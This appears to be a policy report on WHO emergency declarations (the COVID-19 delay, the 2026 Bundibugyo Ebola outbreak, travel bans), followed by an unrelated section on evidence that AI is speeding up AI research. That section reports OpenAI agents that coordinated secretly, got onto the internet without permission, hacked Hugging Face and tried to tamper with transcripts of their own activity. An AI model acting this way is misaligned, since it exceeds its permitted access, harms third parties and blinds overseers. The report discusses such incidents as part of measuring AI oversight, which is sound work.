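The committee's 15 members first discussed the outbreak by teleconference on 22 January. The statement WHO (2020) issued afterwards records "divergent views" and advice against a PHEIC, while the later timeline describes the first day as inconclusive. After Wuhan announced new containment measures, Tedros asked the members to meet again on 23 January, when they were equally divided.

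By that second day they had a good deal of evidence. China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths, and a quarter of the confirmed cases were severe. An early estimate suggested that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. In Wuhan the virus had passed through four generations of cases, and there was some onward spread outside the city. Japan, South Korea and Thailand had all found cases in travellers.

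On an ordinary reading, this evidence met all three parts of the test. A new virus that leads a government to seal off a city of millions is extraordinary, and this one had already spread to other countries. The committee itself proposed an international mission and told every country to prepare for cases, so the outbreak at least potentially required a coordinated response.

Several members of the emergency committee thought it was too early to declare an emergency. They did not know how widely the virus was spreading between people, and nobody had yet confirmed such spread outside China. By 30 January, WHO had evidence of it in several other countries. The test for declaring an emergency did not require that evidence. Unlike the H1N1 and Zika committees, these members treated uncertainty about the disease as a reason to wait.

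Tedros could have declared a PHEIC himself on 23 January, but he accepted the committee's advice not to and publicly described the spread in China as limited. The committee was evenly split, which gave him at least as much room to act as he later had over mpox.

Tedros visited Beijing between the two decisions. A declaration on 23 January might have put the visit at risk, and that may have influenced him, but the Associated Press quotes nothing from the recordings that shows China asking WHO to hold back. When he returned, Tedros reconvened the committee, citing the continuing rise in cases and evidence of person-to-person spread outside China.

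### The lack of a lower alert

Some members wanted to wait partly because there was no alert level below a PHEIC. On 30 January the committee repeated its request for an intermediate alert and suggested finding a way to create one without renegotiating the Regulations.

Patel and George's *Updating the International Health Regulations* lists the all-or-nothing declaration among the causes of the delay, along with weak national surveillance and an unclear notification chart. George and Sadat's *Conclusions and Recommendations of the Project on the World Health Organization* argues that having only one level of emergency makes WHO reluctant to declare and discourages governments from contacting WHO early, because WHO and governments both fear the economic damage that a full emergency could cause.

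An intermediate alert would probably have won a majority on 23 January, since all the members agreed that the situation was urgent, but it may not have given governments any new instructions. That day, the committee advised every country to prepare for containment through surveillance, early detection, isolation and contact tracing. The temporary recommendations of 30 January, in WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020), repeat this advice almost word for word.

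Governments already had most of WHO's advice a week before the declaration, but they lacked a prominent signal that WHO considered the outbreak exceptional. An intermediate alert might have supplied that signal, if governments and the press had paid attention to it. But a committee that announces it is split over whether an event is an emergency may reassure people who would otherwise have prepared.

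### What the eight days meant

WHO's daily situation reports give the number of confirmed cases at the start and end of the delay. The 22 January report covers data up to 21 January, and WHO published the later figures on the morning of the declaration.

| | 22 January | 30 January | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases worldwide | 314 | 7,818 | 25-fold |
| Deaths | 6 | 170 | 28-fold |
| Cases outside China | 4 | 82 | 20-fold |
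| Countries affected outside China | 3 | 18 | 6-fold |

Infections rose less than the 25-fold increase in confirmed cases between 22 and 30 January. On 22 January China was searching for cases in every province and re-examining earlier patients in Wuhan's hospitals, so many of the people whose cases it confirmed over the next week must already have been ill. On 30 January it had another 12,167 suspected cases awaiting confirmation.

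China CDC later reconstructed when people caught the virus, which allows a rough estimate of the real growth. The Associated Press reports that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 from 2 to 30 January. If growth was steady over those 28 days, infections grew by a factor of 100^(8/28) to 200^(8/28), or about 3.7 to 4.5, in eight days. Confirmed cases therefore rose roughly six times as much as infections did.

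Growth was probably not steady, especially after Wuhan's lockdown on 23 January, so the estimate is approximate. It still gives a better idea of the consequences of waiting. When WHO declared the emergency, the outbreak was perhaps four times as large as when the committee first met.

The figures for other countries may matter more, because an earlier declaration would mainly have helped governments outside China. Tracing the contacts of four known patients in three countries is much easier than tracing those of 82 patients in 18. The count rose partly because countries were testing more travellers, and many of the infected travellers had probably caught the virus before 22 January. A declaration that day could not have prevented those infections, but it might have led hospitals to detect them sooner.

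### Could WHO have declared an emergency sooner?

The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. It also thought WHO should have told countries earlier to assume that the virus was spreading between people. The panel argued that WHO should make that assumption for a new respiratory virus of this type unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise.

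Specialist Pharmacy Service's *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, which summarises a chronology of these events, acknowledges that the panel had the advantage of hindsight. WHO had little reliable data on how people caught the virus. Some new viruses do not spread well between people. New influenza strains in poultry workers, for example, often infect nobody else, so a rule that always assumes the worst would sometimes be wrong.

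However, the harm from a mistaken assumption depends on the advice based on it. Telling hospitals to isolate unexplained pneumonia patients and protect their staff does fairly little harm if the assumption is wrong, while closing a border does much more. WHO did recommend precautions for health workers in January, and could have made a stronger case for them by saying that it was assuming the disease spread between people until it had better data.

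WHO's dependence on China is a better excuse for its gentle public tone than for its delay in declaring an emergency. WHO needed China's permission to enter Wuhan, and the two agreed on a visit only on 15 January. But Tedros did not need China's consent to convene the committee or declare an emergency. When he declared one on 30 January, he continued to praise China, and the committee described the declaration as a gesture of support for the country. WHO could have tried the same approach a week earlier.

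Defenders can also point out that governments already knew about the outbreak. WHO had alerted them on 5 January and published guidance between 10 and 12 January and a laboratory test protocol on 13 January. The measures in Thailand and South Korea show that governments could respond without a PHEIC. But WHO's later warnings were less consistent. Its situation reports of 23, 24 and 25 January wrongly gave the global risk as moderate, an error WHO later corrected in its *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020).

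The case for a declaration on 22 or 23 January is therefore strong, but a much earlier one is harder to justify given what WHO knew at the time. On 14 January, WHO had reports of 41 confirmed cases in China, one death and one case abroad, with no confirmed spread between people. If China had told WHO that day what its health chief was telling the provinces, the committee would have had good grounds to support an emergency about two weeks before it did.

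An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and most did little in the weeks after 30 January. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, conceded that even if WHO had declared the emergency on 22 January, "we might still have ended up in the same place", according to *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*.

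## What follows a declaration, and what does reporting cost the country that reports?

Declaring a PHEIC lets WHO's Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which no government has to follow. It also attracts attention and usually some money, though the Regulations don't oblige anyone to pay. Governments must justify travel measures stricter than WHO recommends, but WHO cannot make them lift those measures. So in 2026 Ugandans faced travel bans months after their government had openly reported an Ebola outbreak and then ended it. Such bans plainly do harm, but it is much harder to measure how far they discourage other governments from reporting.

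### What a declaration sets off

The Director-General issues temporary recommendations under Article 15 of the Regulations when declaring a PHEIC. These can range from screening travellers to training hospital staff, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A declaration also allows WHO to share information that affected governments gave it in confidence.

Article 43 limits what governments may do beyond WHO's recommendations. Suppose WHO recommends that countries screen passengers from Varenia for fever, and a neighbour bans them instead. The neighbour must base the ban on scientific principles and the available evidence. The ban must not be more restrictive of travel or more intrusive to people than a reasonably available alternative that would protect the neighbour equally well. The neighbour must also tell WHO about the ban within 48 hours and give its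 public health reasons.

If WHO finds a measure such as a ban unjustified, it may ask the government to reconsider. The government must then review the measure within three months but can decide to keep it. *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, overstates this duty by describing governments as having to revise or remove such measures.

A declaration does not release money automatically either. After the Ebola declaration of May 2026, donors had pledged $498.8 million by 25 May. Three days later the total had fallen to about $290 million because some donors had backed out (Cullinan, 2026, *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*). The response needed roughly $319 million. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, threatened to name the countries that had broken their promises, about the only sanction he had.

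### What a PHEIC means in national law

National law could give even a non-binding declaration legal force, for instance by letting a health minister use emergency powers whenever WHO declares a PHEIC. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), a study in the *Lancet*, searched emergency legislation for the terms "PHEIC" and "pandemic", using government websites, legal databases and reviews of countries' preparedness. Only 16% of the 48 countries mentioned a PHEIC in their laws, while 37.5% (18 countries) mentioned a pandemic.

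A law can let a government act on a PHEIC without mentioning one. Many laws presumably refer to any serious threat to health, and a minister could cite WHO's declaration as evidence of such a threat. Völkerrechtsblog cites research showing that governments routinely invoked the PHEIC in their COVID-19 decrees, and that courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. The *Lancet* study's finding that a declaration rarely has a guaranteed role in national law therefore doesn't mean that governments ignore it.

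### From 30 January to 11 March 2020

When WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against restricting travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had been in China in the previous two weeks. Australia announced a similar ban on 1 February, and Italy stopped flights from China.

Far fewer governments used the time to prepare for cases at home. South Korea had approved a commercial test for the virus by early February, but many other governments did little to expand testing, stock protective equipment or prepare to trace contacts. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month. Italy, which had cut its air links with China early, put eleven northern towns into lockdown on 23 February and the whole country on 10 March.

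WHO meanwhile avoided the word "pandemic" until 11 March, when Tedros used it. According to the legal scholar Villarreal's *Pandemic* (2021), WHO officials said on 24 February that the organization no longer used the category. Two days later, Tedros warned that the word did not fit the facts and might spread fear, but he urged countries to prepare for a potential pandemic.

| | 26 February | 11 March | Increase |
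|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with cases | 38 | 114 | 200% |
| Confirmed cases worldwide | 81,109 | 118,319 | 46% |
| Confirmed deaths | 2,762 | 4,292 | 55% |

Infections had risen by less than half between the two statements, but the number of affected countries had tripled. Villarreal finds it unclear what changed WHO's mind. The word "pandemic" had no legal effect, because no binding agreement defined it at the time, but many governments cited it when they declared national emergencies.

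Many governments would probably have acted in mid-March whatever Tedros called the disease. By 11 March, when he called it a pandemic, hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed, and governments elsewhere could see what was coming. Italy's national lockdown had begun the day before. More than twice as many of the laws in the *Lancet* study mention a pandemic as mention a PHEIC, but that doesn't show that governments ignored the formal declaration and responded to the word "pandemic".

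### Ebola, May 2026

The Bundibugyo virus causes a rare form of Ebola for which no approved vaccine or treatment exists. On 15 and 16 May 2026, laboratories in Kampala, Uganda, confirmed it in two people who had travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both patients needed intensive care, and one died. On 17 May Tedros consulted the two governments and declared a PHEIC, becoming the first Director-General to do so before convening an Emergency Committee.

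WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths reported by Congo's Ituri province. Tedros went through all three parts of the test for declaring an emergency, as critics of earlier declarations had asked WHO to do.

He called the event extraordinary mainly because the outbreak was probably much larger than the count. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which tends to happen when laboratories are testing only a small share of infected people. The two Kampala patients had no apparent link to each other, and few people travel from Ituri to Kampala in any given week, so two infected travellers within a day implied many more infections in Ituri. At least four health workers had also died of what looked like a haemorrhagic fever.

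The Kampala cases showed that the disease had already crossed a border. Tedros argued that countries needed to work together to find out how far the virus had spread and to scale up the response.

Tedros now saw gaps in the data as a reason to act, whereas several committee members had seen them as a reason to wait in January 2020. His approach better fits a test based on risk.

He also thanked both governments for their "frankness in assessing the risk". The virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months by then. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, reports several explanations from WHO officials for the delay in detecting it. Ituri was at war, and health workers were fleeing along with everyone else. Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid. Local laboratories' tests were designed for the more common Zaire strain and missed this one. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to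 Kinshasa, which had the only laboratory in the country that could identify it.

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, complained that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the Regulations, under which WHO supports a country's surveillance rather than replacing it. Tedros was right about the division of labour, but it does little to help if the country's own surveillance has collapsed.

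### Declaring first and consulting afterwards

The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Declaring before the committee met gained two days. That is short compared with two months of undetected spread, but the outbreak was growing quickly, and the extra time may have helped neighbouring countries to alert their hospitals. Declaring early also removed the risk that the committee would hesitate, as committees had over Ebola in 2018 and mpox in 2022.

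WHO's own documents show some of what it lost. The declaration at first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, a city of many millions, but WHO withdrew that case the same day after a second test came back negative. The argument for an emergency did not depend on that patient, but a false report of Ebola in the capital could have done real damage if WHO had not corrected it so quickly.

The advice on travel changed too. On 17 May WHO said that border closures and travel restrictions had "no basis in science". In the temporary recommendations of 22 May, WHO said only that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time" (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The later wording is easier to defend, because research finds that travel restrictions can slow an outbreak for a while. It isn't clear that the committee asked for the change, but outside experts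 are there to catch overstatements like the one of 17 May.

A committee that meets after a declaration is also less free to disagree with it. If the experts had concluded on 19 May that the outbreak was not an emergency, WHO would have had to retract a public declaration. Lucille Blumberg, who chaired the committee, told reporters that "our prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was a PHEIC. The evidence was strong, and the committee may well have reached the same view had it met before the declaration, but outsiders can infer less from agreement that came afterward.

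On balance Tedros was right to go first in this case. The disease was deadly, it had crossed a border, and both governments agreed. The same shortcut would be riskier for an event like H1N1 in April 2009, when nobody yet knew how severe the disease was.

It also would not have solved the problem of January 2020. allAfrica's *Uganda* quotes Tedros as saying he acted under Article 12 "after consulting both health ministers". If either government had objected, he would have had to wait for the committee's advice, so a government that wanted to play down an outbreak could delay a declaration by objecting.

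### The epidemic up to December 2026

The temporary recommendations depended on how close a country was to the outbreak. Congo and Uganda were to report cases to WHO daily, screen departing travellers, and stop patients and their contacts from going abroad. Neighbouring countries were to investigate any suspected case within 24 hours. Countries further away, where WHO rated the risk as low, were mainly to inform travellers and make sure clinics could recognise the disease. All governments were to report any measure affecting international traffic.

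Because temporary recommendations lapse after three months, the committee met again on 18 August and 17 November. Both times it advised continuing the PHEIC, and Tedros agreed. In August the committee commended Uganda for controlling the virus rapidly but called the epidemic's growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The figures below come from that first declaration and from WHO's later updates, including *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

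| Date | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths | Health zones affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | 80 suspected | At least 3 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 60 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 69 |

Only the West African epidemic of 2014–2016 has been larger. The case count doubled between late August and mid-November, rising by about 70 a day, and then rose by about 62 a day in the second half of November. Transmission has therefore stopped accelerating but has not fallen much.

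The situation is better outside Congo. Uganda found no new cases after 16 July. It declared its outbreak over in early August, before the usual 42-day wait had ended, and WHO defended the decision, according to allAfrica. The 42 days ended on 27 August without another case. Kenya and Nigeria each reported cases later in the year, and by mid-November WHO reported that both had begun the 42-day wait.

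The early declaration may have helped these countries, which knew what to look for. It could do much less in eastern Congo, where the main obstacles were war and mistrust. Of the 720 deaths reported there in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres. Health workers were following up about 80% of the people exposed to the virus, against a target of 95%. Vaccines were not ready either. In May, WHO's research lead expected the most promising candidate to take six to nine months just to reach clinical trials. The recommendations of 25 November still called for faster trials, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

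### American withdrawal and the cuts to surveillance

The United States had left WHO four months before the declaration. It had also cancelled about 80% of the global health awards made by USAID, its foreign aid agency. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the cancellations put thousands of community health workers out of work, and that these workers were the people most likely to notice an unusual cluster of deaths. As a result, it says, American officials learned of the outbreak only after it had crossed a border.

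That last point is weak evidence, because hardly anyone else knew sooner. Reporters repeatedly asked Tedros whether the cuts had delayed detection, and he answered that it would be "very difficult to associate it with funding alone". WHO attributed the delay to laboratories using the wrong kind of test, not to a shortage of tests. A better-funded network would have had the same problem at first, but community workers who kept reporting deaths after the standard tests came back negative might have persuaded somebody to send samples to Kinshasa earlier. The cuts probably delayed detection somewhat, but nobody has shown by how many weeks.

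The effect on WHO's own work is clearer. After losing its largest contributor, WHO had to reduce or end some programmes, including in Congo and Uganda. Germany, which became the largest donor, had also been cutting its contributions. The European Union supplied €15 million in humanitarian funding and an air bridge for 100 tonnes of supplies, but Völkerrechtsblog reports that field coordinators still could not meet demand.

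The United States still paid for some outbreak control, but it chose the recipients itself instead of working through WHO. By late May its State Department had announced $112 million in direct aid for the Ebola response and another $80 million for key partners. The United States also arranged to build a quarantine centre for Americans on a Kenyan military base without involving Kenya's health authorities, but a Kenyan court suspended the plan.

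Withdrawal also weakened Article 43, because the American government no longer considers itself bound by the Regulations and so sees no duty to justify a travel ban to WHO. It later imposed some of the strictest travel bans.

### The travel bans of 2026

On 20 May, the committee's chair told reporters that there was no reason for travel restrictions, but Rwanda had already closed its border with eastern Congo (DPA, *WHO*, 2026). By 28 May, fifteen countries had imposed restrictions of some kind. The examples below come mainly from Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) and Al Amir's *Kuwait bans travellers from three Ebola-affected countries* (2026).

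| Country | Measure |
|---|---|
| United States | Barred foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan; from 13 July, kept Americans in Congo off flights home until they had spent 21 days in a third country |
| Canada | Barred residents of the same three countries for 90 days from 27 May; later measures, mainly on travel from Congo, run until February 2027 |
| Jordan | Suspended entry from Congo and Uganda on 19 May |
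| Bahrain | Suspended entry of foreigners from all three countries for 30 days from 19 May |
| Thailand | Required at least 21 days' quarantine for travellers from Congo and Uganda |
| Kuwait | Announced a ban on foreigners from all three countries in early December |
| European Union | Found no evidence that extra border measures were necessary |

By 22 May, Uganda had reported two confirmed cases, both in people infected in Congo and neither known to have infected anyone else. It received much the same treatment as Congo, which had hundreds of suspected cases. South Sudan had no cases.

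A few governments' travel bans can also cut a country's flights to places that never imposed one. The Netherlands had not banned travel from Uganda, but KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, near Kampala. Several countries would not admit crew who had recently been there, so the airline could no longer operate its schedule. Brussels Airlines kept flying by changing its crews' rosters.

When Tedros visited Kampala in June, he said that Uganda was reporting transparently and that the restrictions hurt its economy but did little to stop the disease (allAfrica's *Uganda*, 2026). A Ugandan business association worried about lost trade, tourism and investment, though it mainly blamed misleading news reports.

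Some travel restrictions remained after Uganda's outbreak ended. The Independent Uganda's *Ebola or Politics?* (2026) reported that the United States and Canada were still restricting travellers linked to Uganda in October. When the leader of the opposition asked why, the government's chief whip, a former health minister, pointed to continuing spread in Congo and movement across the border, according to allAfrica. The United Arab Emirates eased its rules for Ugandans, but Kuwait included Uganda in a new ban more than three months after Uganda's outbreak had ended.

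The chief whip had a point, because in early October a Kenyan who lived in Congo fell ill there, travelled through Kampala to Nairobi and died. A rule for anyone who had been in Congo within 21 days would have covered him. A ban on everyone coming from Uganda would too, but it would also cover many people who have been nowhere near the virus. Under Article 43, a government should prefer the narrower rule if it protects people equally well. The Turkish news report *DSÖ'den "Ebola vakalarının görüldüğü ülkelere yönelik seyahat ve ticaret kısıtlaması getirilmemesi" çağrısı* (Arslan, 2026) quotes Tedros as again advising against travel and trade restrictions and promising to keep monitoring them.

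By November the United States was applying something closer to that rule, at least for Congo. It barred anyone who had been there in the past 21 days, including its own citizens, from flights to America, and required every passenger to sign a form (The Rio Times' *Anyone Who Was in Congo Can't Fly to the US* (2026)). The ban is based on exposure rather than nationality, but it is still much stricter than the targeted checks on travellers that WHO recommended the same month.

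African governments restricted travel as well. Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had been in Congo in the previous 30 days, and Uganda closed its border with Congo in late May. Kaseya blamed Western countries for the bans, but Uganda's closure was much the same kind of measure that other countries were imposing on Uganda. Uganda may have had better grounds, because a long land border with an epidemic is a greater danger than a few airline passengers. But the closure also risked pushing people to informal crossings where nobody checks them, as WHO had warned.

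### Omicron, November 2021

After scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified omicron, the United States and more than a dozen other countries banned travel from southern Africa. The American ban covered eight countries. South Africa's foreign ministry called the travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

The bans did little to keep the variant out. They could have worked only if Omicron had still been confined to the countries that found it, but it was already spreading in Europe, whose residents did not face similar bans. The United States lifted its restrictions by the end of December. The bans harmed the countries that had found the variant, and Think Global Health, an online publication on health policy, says the bans also disrupted supplies of protective equipment.

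Governments do not always react this way. When Rwanda reported an outbreak of Marburg virus in 2024, the United States screened arriving travellers for about seven weeks but did not ban them. Marburg is a relative of Ebola that can kill up to 88% of patients, so fear of the disease alone cannot explain the difference. Rwanda traced contacts quickly, cases fell within weeks, and the outbreak was over by the end of the year. The virus also stayed largely within hospitals, which made restraint easier. Even so, Africa CDC criticised the American response as too strict.

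### What travel restrictions achieve

Travel restrictions usually delay the spread of a disease but rarely prevent it. Think Global Health cites research showing that border restrictions could delay an outbreak by more than two months. Restrictions work best when governments impose them before the disease has spread widely and combine them with measures such as testing and quarantine.

Two months can be very valuable to a country that uses them, but in early 2020 several governments imposed a ban and then did little with the time they gained.

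Unlike COVID-19, Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, and generally only from people who are already ill, so a country with working hospitals can contain an imported case fairly easily. This is why the European Union thought entry screening unnecessary. Supporters of stricter rules can answer that symptoms may take up to three weeks to appear, so a temperature check will miss an infected traveller who still feels well. Daily monitoring after arrival, or a quarantine like Thailand's, deals with that problem without a ban.

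Restrictions can also make the outbreak worse. Congo needed foreign doctors, laboratory equipment and protective clothing, which arrive more slowly when airlines stop flying. A ban that keeps out a few infected travellers now could let the epidemic grow and produce more of them later. Nobody has measured this effect in 2026, but it is a strong reason to exempt aid workers and cargo.

### Do these costs discourage reporting?

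Kaseya said in May that Ebola had cost West Africa $53 billion, or 12% of its GDP, which is the best-known estimate of an outbreak's economic cost. Cullinan reports that he dated this to 2018, but the West African epidemic ran from 2014 to 2016. If $53 billion was 12% of GDP, the whole economy was about $440 billion. That is many times larger than the combined economies of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where most of the cases occurred, so the estimate must cover a much wider area.

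The $53 billion also includes losses that reporting didn't cause. An epidemic that kills more than 11,000 people closes markets, schools and clinics whether or not the government tells WHO about it, and hiding it would probably have made the total higher. For a health minister deciding whether to report, the relevant cost is the extra loss from foreign reactions. No estimate of the losses from the 2026 bans separates that extra loss from the damage done by the outbreak itself.

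Tedros warned in Bunia on 30 May that travel bans could discourage countries from reporting openly (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). Think Global Health and Völkerrechtsblog make the same argument, which is plausible and has some historical support. Governments kept quiet under the old Regulations partly to avoid trade restrictions, and China's early silence about SARS had a similar motive. But these explanations concern particular cases, mostly from before 2005, and do not measure how much a ban changes behaviour.

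Recent events, however, suggest that countries will report outbreaks even at the risk of travel bans. Congo and Uganda reported Ebola in May 2026 although every African health minister knew what had happened to South Africa. Kenya reported its imported case in October, when many bans were already in force, and Saudi Arabia then suspended travel to Kenya. In the African outbreaks of 2017–2019, governments typically took two or three days to report an outbreak after detecting it, but much longer to detect it. If fear of bans were the main cause of delay, we would expect the longer wait to come after detection.

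This evidence is limited because it includes only outbreaks that somebody eventually reported. Ebola is also unusually hard to hide. A patient dying of it in a Kampala intensive care unit will attract attention within days, and a government caught concealing the disease loses the foreign help it badly needs. By 20 May a team of 35 experts from WHO and Congo's health ministry had reached Bunia with nearly seven tonnes of supplies. An unexplained cluster of mild pneumonia, like Varenia's in its first week, is easier to hide and brings less help.

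South Sudan had no cases to report but faced bans anyway because of its location. A government next to a known epidemic therefore gains less from silence than one whose outbreak nobody else suspects. Uganda's experience is more discouraging. WHO praised it for controlling the virus and reporting openly, but the countries that had imposed bans did little to ease them quickly.

Travel bans may do more damage to detection than to reporting. Officials can hardly ignore a dangerous virus once they find it, but a finance minister can decline to fund the laboratory that would have found it. South Africa discovered omicron because it sequenced many samples. A country that sequenced very few could have had the same variant and escaped the blame. It would have broken no rule, because the duty to notify WHO begins only when officials assess an event they know about.

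## What evidence of AI acceleration exists, and who could hold it in confidence?

There is now a good deal of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, most of it from inside the companies doing the research. The companies publish some of it, and outside evaluators have seen more in confidence. Governments have a legal right to only a little of it, and no worldwide body has a right to any. The organization that comes closest to holding this evidence in confidence is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, but it needs the companies' permission to see it.

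### What there is to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, and seven from records of how companies work and spend. Those most relevant to acceleration appear below.

| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that AI systems do | How far automation has gone | Companies define and count the work differently |
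| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | How fast AI is progressing | Does not show whether AI caused the progress |
| Split of research spending between people and computing | Whether AI is replacing researchers | Also shifts when a company simply buys more chips |
| Results on research tasks, especially long ones | What AI systems could automate | Real research is messier than a test |
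| Incidents in which AI systems subvert research | How much supervision they need | Counts only what the company notices |

These metrics work best together. For example, a company might let AI systems make more of its important research decisions. That need not be a problem, but it would be much more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were rising at the same time.

The spending split also helps answer the main question about an intelligence explosion, which is whether faster research would keep accelerating or run out of easy ideas. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues express this with *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles.

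Once AI systems do all the research, more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles this workforce, so progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, progress gradually slows, and if *r* is 1, it continues at a steady pace.

Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. But the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and better ones would require companies to disclose their research budgets in more detail.

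Companies also hold the data on a second uncertainty, which is whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. A warning body that knew only how much research AI systems were doing could not tell whether a company was heading for an explosion or a plateau.

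Incidents show whether people still control the research, not how fast it is going. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with transcripts of their own activity, which investigators would normally use to work out what had happened.

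### What companies have published

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The share of R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% earlier in the year to 26% in August.

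That figure depends on what counts as high-level supervision, and it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Other measures give a different impression. By May, AI systems were already writing more than 80% of the company's approved code, up from low single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only one part of research, so someone who saw only the code figure might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had automated most of its research.

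OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures effort instead. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was still lower than the researchers' total working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI processing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

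An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so it doesn't measure what agents achieved. People stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

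OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also thinks the law should require companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself.

Anthropic has called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But figures for only some of a company's models can be misleading. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power it devoted to training them fell by 59.2% over the following week. Its researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

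Those figures imply that total computing power for this kind of training fell by only about 2%, but an inspector who tracked only Astra would have reported a sharp slowdown. A warning body would therefore need figures for a company's whole research programme, which are also the figures most useful to a competitor.

The two companies have since published a more technical measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a language model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies agree not to pass certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

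Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that companies rarely share such data, and that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its AI systems much better at research without changing the measure.

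### Results on long tasks

Outsiders can gather one kind of evidence without a company's private data, by giving publicly available models long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

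METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. To compare models with people, METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even where only a few people tried a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

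At the current rate, an error of that size amounts to about four months of progress. This matters little to somebody asking whether AI is improving quickly, but it matters more to a body whose rule takes effect at a fixed number of hours.

Time horizons also measure what AI systems can do in tests, not how much those systems speed up a company's research. Anthropic's earlier account of its progress, *When AI builds itself*, makes the same point about public benchmarks and concludes that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

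### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR gathered some evidence of AI acceleration at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

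METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimates varied a good deal with the method.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
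| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does.

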